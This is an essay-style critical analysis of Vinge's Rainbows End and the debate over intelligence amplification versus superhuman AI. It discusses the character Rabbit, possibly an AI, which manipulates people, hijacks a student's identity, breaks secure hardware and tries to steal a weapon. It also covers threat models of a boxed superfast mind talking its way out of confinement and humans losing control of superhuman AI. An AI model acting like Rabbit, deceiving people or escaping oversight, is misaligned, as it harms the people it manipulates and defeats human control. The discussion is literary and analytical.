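Rabbit also uses Miri, who never agrees to work for it. In chapter 10 she asks friends on the network how to help her grandfather. The girl who briefly grows rabbit ears suggests finding a graduate student who would love to write about him. Miri searches worldwide and in less than five minutes finds Zulfikar Sharif, a literature student in Oregon. But in the previous chapter Rabbit showed Vaz a picture of Sharif and said it would sometimes speak through him. Either Rabbit influenced Miri's search, or it knew her well enough to predict what she would find.

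### Three people in one voice

Miri appears to Sharif as a stern woman in black and persuades him to give her full access to his wearable. Rabbit soon has access too. When Robert first visits the university library, someone using Sharif's voice sends him to the loading dock and past the building's security (chapters 11 and 12). The real Sharif says he lost contact and was as surprised as anyone.

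Parker tells Sharif that he could be a committee, with one member who supplies the remarks about poetry. Parker thinks trust has to begin with a meeting in person. Sharif promptly points out of the window to a bench below, where his physical self is waving. The wave proves that there is a real Sharif, but he may not be the one who has been talking.

When Robert asks Miri how much of Sharif was her, even she isn't sure, because she, Rabbit and the real student were sometimes all mixed together (chapter 27). Sharif thinks at least two others controlled him. He could often still see and hear while they did, and he believes they drew inspiration from his questions and then changed them for their own purposes. He came to treasure the altered questions because he would never have thought of them himself (chapter 35).

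For a while, the three minds together conduct a better interview than Sharif could alone, although they want different things and none of them is fully in charge. Rabbit chose Sharif partly because an Indian citizen would mislead the Americans if they identified him. As a result, the Americans question Sharif for several weeks, his university dismisses him, and he returns to Kolkata.

### A guide to the next thirty minutes

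On the night of the break-in, Miri finds the plotters under the university and cuts the optical fibre through which Vaz has been watching them. This also cuts off Rabbit, but just before the connection breaks, Rabbit sends Robert a guide to surviving the next thirty minutes (chapter 26). The guide travels through the spies' own military network as a single enormous packet of two megabytes, from which the spies learn that Rabbit has broken into the network.

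Robert reads the contents page like the professor he used to be. The spelling and layout are perfect, but the headings don't match each other and the grammar is poor. He thinks a gang of barely literate people must have written it in a great hurry. The executive summary has a heading but no text. One appendix argues that Scooch-a-mout, the mascot of one of the two belief circles fighting over the library, should be the library's lord.

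The advice itself is useful. Parker's pacemaker is failing, and Rabbit explains which door will open with a keycard that should not work. The card does work. Rabbit is less sure about Vaz. It lists four things he might be doing:

- blowing up the laboratories
- sabotaging them in a way that nobody will notice until later
- installing or hiding software that gives him control of their research
- shipping out biological material

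Rabbit prefers the software idea but admits that it doesn't know. Vaz later tries to ship out his mice, so one of Rabbit's suggestions was right, though Rabbit didn't recognise it as the answer.

The guide's style could come from several people who each wrote a chapter, or from one person or program assembling borrowed text in a few seconds.

The spies' analysts disagree about what the break-in means. Their psychologists attribute it to childish vanity. Others suspect Rabbit is China, or a terrorist who is turning the laboratories into a weapons factory. Vaz plays down the danger because a close investigation might expose his own project. Then the analysts find that some pictures from the laboratories are false, and that the false area is moving at the speed of a fast walk. Rabbit is hiding Robert and Miri as they return to the laboratories. Mitsuri says they cannot stop it, but Braun says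 he can.

### How one revocation spreads

Braun has discovered that Rabbit depends on a single authority, Credit Suisse, for the digital certificates that let it use other people's machines. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain person, program or company, and it can also allow the holder to sign certificates for others. A computer that receives a certificate checks the signature, then checks the issuer's certificate, and continues up the chain until it reaches an authority it already trusts. Vinge calls the authority at the top an "apex" authority. If any certificate in the chain has been revoked, the computer rejects everything that depends on it.

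Suppose one apex authority vouches for 100 agents, and each agent vouches for 100 more. Revoking one agent voids 101 certificates, its own and the 100 it issued. Revoking the apex authority voids all of them:

100 + (100 × 100) = 10,100

With one more layer of the same kind, the total would be 1,010,100.

If Rabbit controls only one agent and the 100 certificates below it, the other 9,999 agents belong to bystanders. Braun would do far less harm if he could revoke only that branch. But Rabbit's certificates reach it through "billions of unknown paths", and Braun only knows where the paths begin.

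A second authority can keep part of the system working. If 20 of the 100 agents also have certificates from another apex authority that everyone trusts, those 20 and the 2,000 below them will still work, and the other 8,080 certificates will fail. Rabbit has a few such alternatives, although none is as useful as Credit Suisse.

The failures are also spread over time. Systems that need immediate notice receive a direct warning, while others keep accepting a certificate until their last approval of it expires. If each approval lasts ten minutes and the approvals started at random times, about a tenth will expire each minute.

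In the real world of 2006, losing a certificate might have stopped a program from making a secure connection. In the novel, the Secure Hardware Environment requires proof of trust even when data moves between parts of a single processor, so revoking a certificate can cut someone off from files and computing power as well as from other people.

### The attack and its victims

In the novel's world, thousands of certificates are revoked every hour because of fraud, court orders or unpaid debts. Most of these revocations affect one person or a small company. Credit Suisse, one of the ten largest apex authorities in the world, is the first to issue global revocations (chapter 28). Rabbit is surprised that the European Union has so much power over an authority in another sovereign country.

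Braun expects a tenth of Europe's system of trust to fall into chaos within half an hour, and he knows the attack will end his career. Aircraft and trains across Europe stop smoothly, without any deaths. The emergency services cope with only some of the billion failures.

The damage in San Diego is worse than anyone expected. Rabbit has been helping to run the mock battle at the library, apparently by borrowing nearby computers. When Rabbit's certificates fail, the local network and the mesh of localizers fail too. A forklift robot loses its position, falls over the edge of a slope and crushes a woman's leg (chapter 30). The motors that help keep the library upright need the same position data, so the building begins to topple. Marines save it by firing new network nodes through its walls (chapter 31).

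Braun could not have foreseen the worst danger. Bob Gu commands the American forces, which have nuclear weapons in the air above San Diego in case terrorists have taken over the laboratories. During the attack, 5 per cent of the American analysts assessing the threat disappear from the network. This should be impossible, because none of them should depend on a Swiss certificate. The remaining analysts argue about what the disappearances mean. Less than a minute before Vaz's cargo is due to leave, Bob loses verified contact with his superiors and has to choose a response alone.

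He learns the reason later. Rabbit had compromised the Secure Hardware Environment, and planners in the Department of Homeland Security and the Marine Corps had been working in support of Rabbit (chapter 33). After Rabbit visited Vaz's office, Vaz's analysts had concluded that the secure layer was sound. They may have been wrong, or Rabbit may have broken it later. Either way, the Americans might never have noticed the breach without Braun's attack.

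The attack does not stop Rabbit at once. It has programs filing legal appeals against the most damaging revocations, and it appears to Robert and Miri in a distorted version of Sharif's body. It wants them to keep a shipment of fruit flies from Vaz by dropping the containers onto a lower tray, which it says leads to an incinerator. Miri has kept her own copy of the laboratory map and sees that the tray leads to the launcher. Rabbit is trying to steal the flies, although it doesn't know what Vaz plans to do with them, and mind control is only one of several guesses it offers. The flies are a decoy Vaz is using to keep Rabbit away from his mice.

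By now Rabbit's image freezes, and Rabbit takes two seconds to answer Miri. It tells her that it hates her, shouts that it will expose Vaz, and stops in the middle of a sentence. After a silence, Robert hears a faint "help", and the image vanishes.

### A human, a machine or a mind made of people

Braun predicts that if Rabbit is human, the revocation will probably destroy its access to its own files and leave only what is in its natural memory. If Rabbit is an artificial intelligence, nothing will be left (chapter 27). Justin Alexander, who writes the website The Alexandrian, has proposed another possibility, that Rabbit arose by itself from the novel's system of layered subcontracting.

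| If Rabbit is | The attack removes | What should remain |
|---|---|---|
| A gifted human | Tools, files and contacts | A person with an ordinary memory |
| A machine intelligence | The processors and data it uses | Nothing, unless it has copies or other certificates |
| A mind made of contracts and people | The links between its members | The people, who could form new links |

Rabbit behaves most like a human. It boasts, sulks, holds grudges and gives Vaz a Hitler salute as a joke. Miri, who has also taken over Sharif, thinks the rival who speaks through him may be about as sharp as she is. In "Fast Times at Fairmont High", Bertie Todd also poses as other people, finds drugs for his friends and gets them to work on projects they don't understand. Given children like these, Braun's bet that Rabbit was a fourteen-year-old was reasonable.

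Rabbit does so much that it is hard to believe it is one human working alone. On the last night it helps to direct a crowd of hundreds of thousands, watches the laboratories through a dozen cameras, fakes what other people see and fights a legal battle, all while talking to Robert and Miri. A person could do this only by leaving most of it to programs or other people. Rabbit's disappearance doesn't help to show what it is, because a healthy teenager whose equipment had stopped working would vanish from Robert's view just as completely as a dying program. Its last word is more suggestive. Rabbit has just acted out a comic death, imitating the Wicked Witch of the West, and the quiet plea for help that follows does not sound like part of the performance, though a frightened human might say it too.

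Two reviewers considered whether Rabbit might be an artificial intelligence. In MIT Technology Review, Stewart Brand called Rabbit the novel's "hidden hero", whose power is matched by its juvenile humour, and asked what it would portend if it were an artificial intelligence. "Hero" seems too generous, since Rabbit helps to injure Alice and then tries to steal a weapon. John Walker, in a hostile review on Fourmilab, also thought Rabbit might be an autonomous artificial intelligence, and counted it among the plot's absurdities. A program could plausibly attend to many places at once, and it would lose its abilities piece by piece as other people's processors stopped accepting it. But Vinge gives no sign that anyone built Rabbit, and he uses both "it" and "he" for the character, sometimes in the same scene.

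Alexander's reading starts from Vinge's 1993 essay, which lists routes to superhuman intelligence. One is that large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Alexander thought Vinge had already written about the other routes. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, for example, he found a machine mind, people closely joined to computers and biologically improved minds all existing together. He took Rabbit to be the remaining route, a network that had woken up. He argued that cancelling Rabbit's certificates has such a severe effect because "it's literally killing his brain". He called this reading a gut feeling that came to him late in the novel, and he planned to reread the book with it in mind.

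Several details support him. Rabbit tells Vaz in Barcelona that markets work better than government programmes, and that you only have to fool the market into cooperating. It calls Robert and Miri its hands. Miri thinks it is "nothing without us" (chapter 27). During the attack it discovers that it depends on Credit Suisse for more than it had realised, as might happen to a mind that had grown unplanned out of other people's contracts. The missing American analysts would also make sense if Rabbit were partly made up of people who thought they were working for someone else.

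None of this is decisive. A human seldom knows which certificates his software relies on, so Rabbit's surprise could be ordinary ignorance. The revocation would cripple a machine running on borrowed processors as badly as it would a network of people. Rabbit's use of thousands of contractors doesn't show that they do its thinking, since they could be following its instructions. Chumlig argues with Rabbit about Juan's welfare as an employee might argue with a manager. Rabbit also has the same tastes and tells the same bad jokes wherever it appears, and Alexander doesn't explain how separate contracts would produce such a consistent personality.

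The composite Sharif shows that several people can speak as one person in this world, but his interests kept changing and he kept losing track of the conversation. Rabbit is much more unified. Rabbit is very unlikely to be an unaided human. The evidence fits a machine that hires people about as well as it fits a mind made of people, and Rabbit could still be a human with extraordinary software.

Alexander's answer would matter most for intelligence amplification. In his essay, Vinge treated the awakening of networks and their users as part of that approach. If Rabbit is such a mind, people have helped to create a superhuman intelligence by taking small jobs from strangers, and most of them don't know about it or share its aims.

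Vinge never confirmed any of these readings in print. He was still discussing the sequel in a talk in February 2007, but he never published it.

### Why nobody can tell

In *Rainbows End*, amplification has raised what people can do so far that a superhuman performance no longer stands out. Rabbit can work in a dozen places at once, speak many people's languages and produce an expert on any subject. In a world of ordinary people, these abilities would show that it wasn't a normal human being, but in the novel a clever schoolgirl can do some of the same things. After meeting the girl with the rabbit ears, Miri starts searching for clues to her identity, but she knows she would learn little even from proof of the girl's age, because some fifth-graders are "scary" (chapter 10).

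The other tests fail too. Colin Harvey pointed out in Strange Horizons that people in the novel routinely attend meetings through images that others can hijack. Rabbit's certificates are genuine and its references are good. Network delays give only a rough idea of where a caller is. Meeting in person works better, but Sharif's wave from the bench shows that it proves little about the voice upstairs.

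Harmless people cause the same confusion. Xiu Xiang shares a home with Robert's former wife Lena, a psychiatrist who cannot walk. Lena watches through Xiang's lenses and tells her what to say, and Miri calls the pair a "joint entity". People at Fairmont High come to think Xiang has a genius for human relations (chapter 34). Robert notices that Xiang has become surprisingly perceptive about Parker, but he never suspects that Lena is listening. The two women mean well and have made each other much happier, but people who talk to Xiang still don't realize that they are also talking to Lena.

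Vaz makes the most damaging mistake by taking Rabbit's vanity and bad jokes as signs of limited talent. He knows better after Rabbit appears in his office, but he doesn't tell his allies about the visit because he needs Rabbit's help to deceive them.

### Rivera's cure

Two months after the mock battle, Robert visits the library and finds Rivera running a new department there (epilogue). When they talk about Rabbit's promises, Robert says he believes Rabbit is gone, because a fulfilled promise would be spectacular and he hasn't seen one. His evidence is Blount, who has returned to the university as an entry-level administrative assistant and, Robert assumes, has given up his ambitions. But the job now has no upper limit on promotion, and the dean Blount works for was once a secretary in the same division. If Blount asked Rabbit for a way back into power, he may have received the first step.

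Then Robert realises that Rivera has not slipped into Mandarin once. Rivera still speaks it, but now he chooses when, and he has not had a seizure for more than six weeks. Research groups in Turkey and Indonesia developed the treatment. It doesn't work for most people with his condition, but he has one of the genetic types most likely to respond, and the groups sought him out.

Rivera admits that this could be a coincidence. If luck alone would bring him such a cure once in ten years, the chance of it arriving in any particular two-month period would be about one in 60. But even if the cure came from Rabbit, that doesn't show Rabbit is still alive. Rabbit could have set the research groups to work before the attack, and contractors who don't know their employer have no reason to stop when that employer disappears.

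Rivera's other evidence suggests that someone is still active. In a matter of weeks he has reached agreements with the belief circles that should have taken a year, and he thinks somebody is helping him. But he has received no gloating message, and Rabbit would have to have changed a good deal to keep a promise this large without boasting about it.

Sharif's rescue of Robert is weaker evidence. Soon after Rabbit vanished, the real Sharif made contact with Robert, who was lying beside the molten rock, and sent rescuers. The police later insisted that Sharif could not have done this without help from terrorists (chapter 35). But Rabbit and Miri had been keeping him out of his own equipment, and both had lost their connections by then, so he may simply have regained control of it.

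If Rabbit survived, that would count against the simplest version of the theory that it is an artificial intelligence, since Braun expected the attack to destroy one completely. A program with copies elsewhere could have recovered, and so could a human who bought new equipment. A mind made of people could have returned most easily, because its members were still there and only needed new contracts. Rivera might be one of them. He now holds high rank in both belief circles, including the one whose mascot Rabbit's guide had praised, and he spends his days connecting strangers around the world.

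Robert wonders whether the Mysterious Stranger was a god or has become one, "a trickster god". He had been glad to think Rabbit's promise to him was dead. Rivera seems less troubled. He is well and his work is succeeding, although he cannot tell whether he or Rabbit persuaded the people who agree with him so quickly.

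## Whether amplifying people is the safer route

By the time Vinge wrote the scenes with Rabbit, he had been asking for more than ten years whether intelligence amplification was a safer path to superhuman intelligence than AI. He never concluded that it was. In his later talks, he worried less about whether the path began with a person or a machine, and more about how fast the change happened and how many people could share in it.

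### Vinge's doubts from 1993 to 2010

In the original version of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Vinge wrote that he had hoped his discussion of IA would turn up some clearly safer approaches. Looking back over his proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them, and he found some "a little scarey on their face". An informal reviewer had pointed out that IA for individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Evolution, Vinge added, has taught humans to see competition as deadly, even though losers in the modern world can often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". Even an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity could be a nightmare, he wrote, referring readers to Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*. A later version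 of the essay kept the point about the elite without crediting the reviewer, and omitted the remark about the Internet being a nightmare.

By September 2005, eight months before *Rainbows End* came out, Vinge was more willing to recommend IA. In a talk for the Accelerating Change conference, he described a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours, with as little warning as an avalanche (Vinge, 2005). It could begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup or at the climax of an arms race. He thought people should try for a soft takeoff instead, and that IA was an attractive way to do it. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, and it might help them keep up as the runaway approached. The Internet might also let very large numbers of thoughtful people watch and give advice. He acknowledged that these efforts might not slow the change.

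In the same talk, Vinge passed on an objection from his friend Mike Gannis. In Vinge's paraphrase, Gannis said that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, which may now be suicidal, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis would joke that if people were going to turn themselves into gods anyway, he trusted only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection, though not the joke, and suggested two ways to reduce the danger. He argued that society should strongly encourage public research on IA, because nobody could ban secret military research on it. He also argued that as many people as possible should benefit from it, because humanity as a whole is already wiser than any single human and technology can draw on that wisdom a little at a time.

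The policy in *Rainbows End* is nearly the opposite. Armies and intelligence services use Just-in-Time Training, although Miri says it is illegal. A technique that governments want and the public cannot legally have will probably develop in secret, and its victims will have trouble sharing what they know. Rivera, one of the victims in the novel, has to wait years for a cure.

Vinge (2010) returned to the question in a July talk at a conference on applications of AI. He noted that many Singularity enthusiasts find IA comforting because, if they are growing cleverer themselves, they may be able to follow the change as people followed earlier technological revolutions. He did not think extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but he said it could also come gradually. He was less hopeful about the biological half of the partnership,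 which he said "doesn't have legs" in this context, apparently meaning that people cannot extend a brain very far.

Gradual change is safer only if people can stop when it starts to go wrong. In Rainbows End, Alice Gu takes her training one assignment at a time, but she continues even after it starts to go wrong.

### Where Vinge placed "Fast Times at Fairmont High"

Most readers have taken the San Diego stories to be about amplification through wearable computers. Finney's review of the novella was mostly about displays and networked clothing, and he mentioned Juan's drug mainly to say that it had not convinced him. The audiobook's publisher advertised a future of "wireless mind links and wearable computers" in a summary that appears in SFFaudio's *Review of Fast Times at Fairmont High by Vernor Vinge*. Goldstein's article presented "Synthetic Serendipity" in much the same way.

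Vinge classified the novella differently in the September 2005 talk, where he listed works of fiction that illustrated each path to the Singularity. He put "Fast Times at Fairmont High" under "fine-grained distributed systems", next to Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus*, and again under bioscience. He did not include it among his examples of interface research taken to its limit, which were Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" and his own "Bookworm, Run!".

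A fine-grained distributed system is an enormous number of small networked processors, sensors and moving parts spread through the environment. Vinge later called this path Digital Gaia. According to Gizmodo, he defined it in a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum* as the network of embedded microprocessors becoming effective enough to count as a superhuman being. He had hinted at the idea in 1993, when he wrote that if networks reached into everyday objects, it might seem as if all our artefacts had suddenly woken up.

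His categories shifted over the years, and so did the meaning of "IA".

| Path | 1993 essay | September 2005 talk | 2008 article | July 2010 talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | Separate path | Separate path | Separate path | Separate path |
| Networks and their users | Part of IA | Separate path | Separate path | Separate path |
| Interfaces | Part of IA | Part of IA | The whole of IA | Part of IA |
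| Biology | Separate path | Part of IA | Separate path | Part of IA, with little room to grow |
| Embedded devices | A passing remark | Separate path | Digital Gaia | Digital Gaia |

The two headings suit the novella. Juan uses scattered network nodes to find the mice, and his pills, William's new nervous system and perhaps the mice come from biology. Of the early readers, Garcia came closest to Vinge's view, since he listed localizers and ubiquitous networks first among the story's features.

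However, a list in lecture notes is not a full interpretation. Vinge may have left the novella out of the interface category because "Bookworm, Run!", with its radio link to a brain, was a purer example. The list also leaves out the novel, which he had not yet published. And the children do rely on interfaces, since they can use the nodes only through their lenses and clothes. The common reading is right about what the characters use, but it misses where Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise, which was in the world around the boy and through the drug in his blood.

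This makes the stories less reassuring about IA. An interface has a user who can presumably decide what to do with it, but Digital Gaia need not have one. In 2010 Vinge called Digital Gaia a clear and credible path to the Singularity, and said that if it resembled any religion, it was animism, the belief that objects have spirits. When the mesh of localizers fails in *Rainbows End*, the people inside the toppling library can do nothing about it. The biological path does keep a person at the centre, but Vinge thought it would soon reach its limits.

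### Whether human values would stay in charge

Supporters of the human-centred route usually begin by arguing that a superhuman mind that grew out of a person should still care about what people care about. The best outcome Vinge could imagine in 1993 was that humans would become their own successors, and that knowing their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. In 2010 he borrowed the writer David Brin's picture of computers as an extra layer of the brain that supplies processing power, while the organic part still supplies desires and goals.

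Brin's arrangement keeps the part of the mind that Gannis distrusted, and the novel gives Gannis some support. Vaz's wish to save civilisation is a very human goal, and it leads him to mind control. More intelligence would not have made him, or the cruel Robert Gu, less dangerous.

But Gannis compared humans with designed machines, whose designers can leave aggression out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny that anyone now builds AI this way. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish building a mind from growing one, and accuse companies of trying to grow minds that nobody can understand. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI developers cannot choose to leave out aggression, because they do not choose what the mind contains. A machine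 without human aggression might also lack human kindness. Vinge had written that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Gannis gives a good reason to fear enhanced humans, but he does not show that machines would be better.

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend, and they think it is largely solved already in people, since the cleverest humans have the same basic social motives as everyone else. They have fairly small changes in mind. Their enhanced researchers would be one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, with the same emotions and the same kind of brain, and would not have to stay sane while their minds grew a million times larger. Gannis was talking about gods, so someone could agree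 with him and still accept Yudkowsky and Soares's view of these smaller enhancements.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people are right to worry about a power grab by amplified humans. They expect the danger to be manageable only if the candidates start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. The first condition is harder to check than it sounds, since Vaz would pass most tests of altruism.

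Values may also change during enhancement. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, which he thought would undermine the idea of a separate self. It would then be hard to say whose values had survived. Brain implants add a more ordinary danger, because a government could use a device that reads and stimulates the brain to detect a dissenting thought and punish it. If all its citizens had implants, the government would already be connected to their minds and would not need a virus and an advertisement to reach them, as Vaz does.

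### Whether people could keep up

Vinge argued in 2005 that IA might also be safer because the people in charge would improve along with their machines. In 2010 he added that humans and their near-term enhancements have the advantage of moving first. He thought they could keep up with the early events, and perhaps influence them, despite the limits of biology.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, explained why the advantage might not last. People can improve themselves somewhat by practising and learning, and some discoveries make further discoveries easier, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI might be able to rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting, and he thought that its intelligence could then rise extremely fast.

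The human's share of the work limits how much a partnership with a computer can speed it up. If a person takes ten hours to solve a problem, and a computer can take over everything except one hour of judgement, the pair can never work more than ten times faster than the person alone, however fast the computer is. To go faster, the person has to hand some of the judgement to the machine too.

Competition would push companies and armies to stop waiting for human approval. In 1993 Vinge imagined a captive mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers, and argued that it would soon talk its way out. If a mind that fast had to wait one minute for a human to approve a decision, the wait would feel like almost two years. A company or an army that skipped this step would gain an enormous advantage, and Vinge believed such advantages were irresistible.

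The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a faster connection to the brain would not solve the problem. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives his three reasons for doubting brain implants: they carry serious health risks, the senses are already hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Bostrom put the capacity of the retina at nearly 10 million bits per second, about ten times what Vinge had hoped to get from a link into the optic nerve. Someone who reads 300 words a minute takes in about 30 characters a second, or 240 bits at eight bits a character, so the eye could deliver some 40,000 times as much data. Readers are slow because they have to understand what they read, and an implant would have to speed that up as well. Bostrom thought this would mean replacing almost the whole brain with a machine, and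 anyone who could build such a machine would not need to put it in a person.

This argument supports Vinge's choice of lenses over implants, but it also implies a limit on the lenses, which can bring Juan any fact without making him think faster. Bostrom also doubted that anyone could copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, because each brain stores its concepts in its own way. Just-in-Time Training would have to overcome this difficulty, and Vinge does not explain how it does.

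Bostrom was more hopeful about biology. He thought that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. One method is iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory goes through many rounds of selection within a single human generation. Another is "spell-checking", which removes the small mutations that everybody carries. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* shows biological enhancement possibly reaching a weak form of superintelligence on its own, and also contributing to AI research, since cleverer people would be better at that too. If so, biology would not remain a separate route for long, and might even shorten the route through AI.

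Networks of people have fewer obvious limits. Bostrom thought a large organisation, or even the whole Internet, could become superintelligent through better communication, incentives and ways to combine what its members know. But he and Vinge mostly expected machines to take over as the source of growth. Vinge pointed out in 2010 that the human side of the network can never have more than a few billion members, while the machine side can grow far larger. One member of the reading group argued that a team of people with steadily improving AI would have no upper limit, and another replied that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. The team might still answer to people, as the first member wanted, but only as long as those people could judge its work.

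### Whether everyone could take part

Wide participation is Vinge's main answer to the sinister elite. If everyone can use the tools, nobody gets far enough ahead to rule the rest. In *Rainbows End*, the amateurs who spot the July epidemic are schoolchildren in Algiers, an example of the wide participation he hoped for.

The stories also show why wide access might not be enough. If all eight billion people on Earth took a drug like Juan's, which works on about one person in a thousand, it would amplify about eight million of them. Luck would have created an elite, and no policy on access could change that. Lenses and clothes are much easier to share than biological amplification, but they do less for the mind.

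People can also take part in a group's thinking without having a say in what it does. In his 1993 proposal for software that would help groups to think, Vinge warned that in a political meeting it would only enforce the power of whoever made the rules. He removed the warning from the later version, but it describes Rabbit's unwitting contractors quite well. The American analysts take part more knowingly. Their swarms can sift a thousand conjectures at once, as the review in MIT Technology Review noted, but they can also collapse into disputes over procedure. On the night of the break-in, they are still arguing when Bob has to act.

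Wider access would also reach the people Vaz fears. *HIA and X-risk part 1 (2025)*, a November 2025 blog post whose author works on human intelligence amplification, replies that helping is harder than harming. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but operating requires knowing where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. Since good results need more ideas than bad ones, extra intelligence should benefit good efforts more. The post also argues that enhancement available to everyone strengthens the majority that restrains dangerous people, whereas a technology that only a few possess can help those few escape restraint.

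This is a reasonable argument about averages, but one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. Some harm also takes a great deal of intelligence, such as Vaz's virus, which less gifted enemies of freedom could not have made.

People who refuse enhancement, or cannot have it, would depend on the goodwill of everyone else. In 1993 Vinge hoped they would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". In 2010 he suggested a selfish reason for humanity's successors to be kind: any being can suffer a disaster, and ordinary humans would be an "all-purpose backup" from which civilisation could start again. This is a weak guarantee, because a backup does not have to be free and a few thousand people on an island might be enough.

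### Enhancing people before building superhuman AI

Since 2025 the debate has centered on whether human enhancement or superhuman AI should come first. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement first and superhuman AI much later, ideally after researchers have learned how to make it safe. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They think the alignment problem can be solved, but that today's researchers are too far from a solution and, worse, cannot tell when they have one.

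In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers with alchemists, who could not tell the difference between knowing how to turn lead into gold and only believing they knew. Scientists can usually learn from such mistakes, but a failure with superhuman AI might kill everyone. Einstein found general relativity from slight evidence, mostly by thinking, so people can sometimes solve a hard problem without a long series of failures. Slightly enhanced researchers might do this more reliably. They might notice when they were rationalising, and reach the point where the plans they expected to work did work.

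The plan depends on this last step, and the evidence for it is weak. *SRG 4* listed how IQ relates to reflection and to the ability to avoid catastrophic errors as a question for further research. If the connection is weak, enhancement could produce people who are better at defending their mistakes. Vaz is a fictional but believable example of a brilliant man who badly misjudges both Rabbit and himself.

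*HIA and X-risk part 1* makes a broader case, and begins with the most common objection, that a world with more clever people will have more clever people building dangerous AI. One answer it gives is a "reversal test", a form of argument taken from Bostrom. Making everyone less intelligent would not make humanity safer, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible one, so raising it would probably help. But someone who holds the objection would reject the first step, because if talented people drive AI forward, a slightly less intelligent world would have more time before dangerous AI is built. The paper concedes that the test is not really a proof.

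Other arguments in the post are more persuasive. Millions of enhanced scientists could cure diseases and create wealth, which would remove much of the stated reason for building superhuman AI. More intelligent AI developers might recognize the danger sooner, much as someone who understands exponential growth is frightened by the first thousand cases of an epidemic. Developers who now dismiss their critics as ignorant would find that harder to do if the critics were clearly smarter and better informed than they were. These arguments all require a large number of enhanced adults to exist before the dangerous systems do.

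Enhancing people biologically could take decades. A child conceived in 2027 after embryo selection would turn 25 in about 2053. Bostrom's iterated selection would avoid a wait of twenty years or more between rounds, but the final embryo would still have to grow up. In 2014, a member of the *SRG 4* reading group suggested that enhanced people might solve the problem, "assuming we last long enough for them to mature". A treatment for adults would be quicker. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some biotechnology researchers see promising near-term approaches, though they are very unsure that any would work.

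Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their critics about the timing. They write that enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot run alongside AI development. Even if AI helped doctors raise people's intelligence well above Einstein's, those people could not solve alignment during an AI race. They would need years or decades, so governments would first have to shut down the AI companies.

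Some people who favour a shutdown oppose the plan to enhance humans afterwards. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of hiding their real aim, a future in which superior "posthumans" replace the human species. It quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once people could have enhanced ones. The reviewer doubts that anyone could ever control a machine that keeps rewriting itself, and calls for a permanent ban. If that is right, enhanced researchers could not solve the problem either. The charge of concealment does not fit the enhancement plan very well, since the supplement openly discusses a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses". The remark about children is more serious for anyone who hopes that enhancement will stay voluntary. It would also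 trouble Vinge's supporters, because he too hoped that humans would become their own successors.

Vinge would have objected to the ban. In 1993 he wrote that laws against such research only ensure that someone else gets there first, and in 2005 he still saw very good arguments that bans were futile. He therefore expected IA to advance alongside AI and help people cope with it. Yudkowsky and Soares say this combination cannot work. If he was right about bans and they are right about speed, amplifying people would come too late to help.

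Vinge's own novel suggests that a ban might be possible. States with as much control over chips as the Secure Hardware Environment gives them could probably stop most people from training a forbidden AI. But they would also be able to watch everyone, and they might not notice if somebody like Rabbit broke the system.

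## The imagined 2025 and the real one

Vinge set *Rainbows End* in about 2025 and spent about five years writing it. In the Locus interview *Vernor Vinge* (2008), he said that any near-future novel may look silly before it goes out of print, but that events had threatened to make this one look silly before he handed it in. He kept revising it to stay ahead of the daily news.

Vinge had been working on *Rainbows End* for some time when he heard that Google was digitising library books, so he changed the emphasis of the library plot. He had one character think that the books had already been digitised and another explain why it still matters. He kept the shredder because the image was a nightmare for librarians, although he knew that no real librarian was suggesting such a thing. He also noticed a legal advantage, since the machine destroys each book as it scans it and so leaves only one copy.

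Vinge thought it "very reasonable" that everything published before 2000 would be digital and accessible by 2025. He was about half right, since Google scanned tens of millions of books but copyright still prevents people from reading many of them in full online. He had expected a 2008 agreement between Google and the Authors Guild to have momentous consequences, but a judge rejected it in 2011.

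Vinge called *Rainbows End* "an entirely straightforward extrapolation" of trends that were still going strong. In the same interview he praised Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*, which argues that ordinary statistics fail wherever unlimited surprises are possible. Vinge added that more intelligence makes such surprises more likely, which is a good reason to distrust any extrapolation about computers. The biggest surprise was the general-purpose AI model that anyone can talk to. Vinge's characters have nothing like it, except possibly Rabbit. When they need expertise, they search for it or find a person who has it.

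### Reviewers and engineers

When Vinge's novel came out, Publishers Weekly called its computer technology dazzling but complained that the book "lacks dramatic tension" and too often felt like a textbook introduction to its world. The second complaint is understandable, since much of the novel shows people learning to use equipment. But the reviewer also mistook Vaz's project for a deadly biological weapon whose nature never becomes clear, and so missed the mind control that provides much of the suspense.

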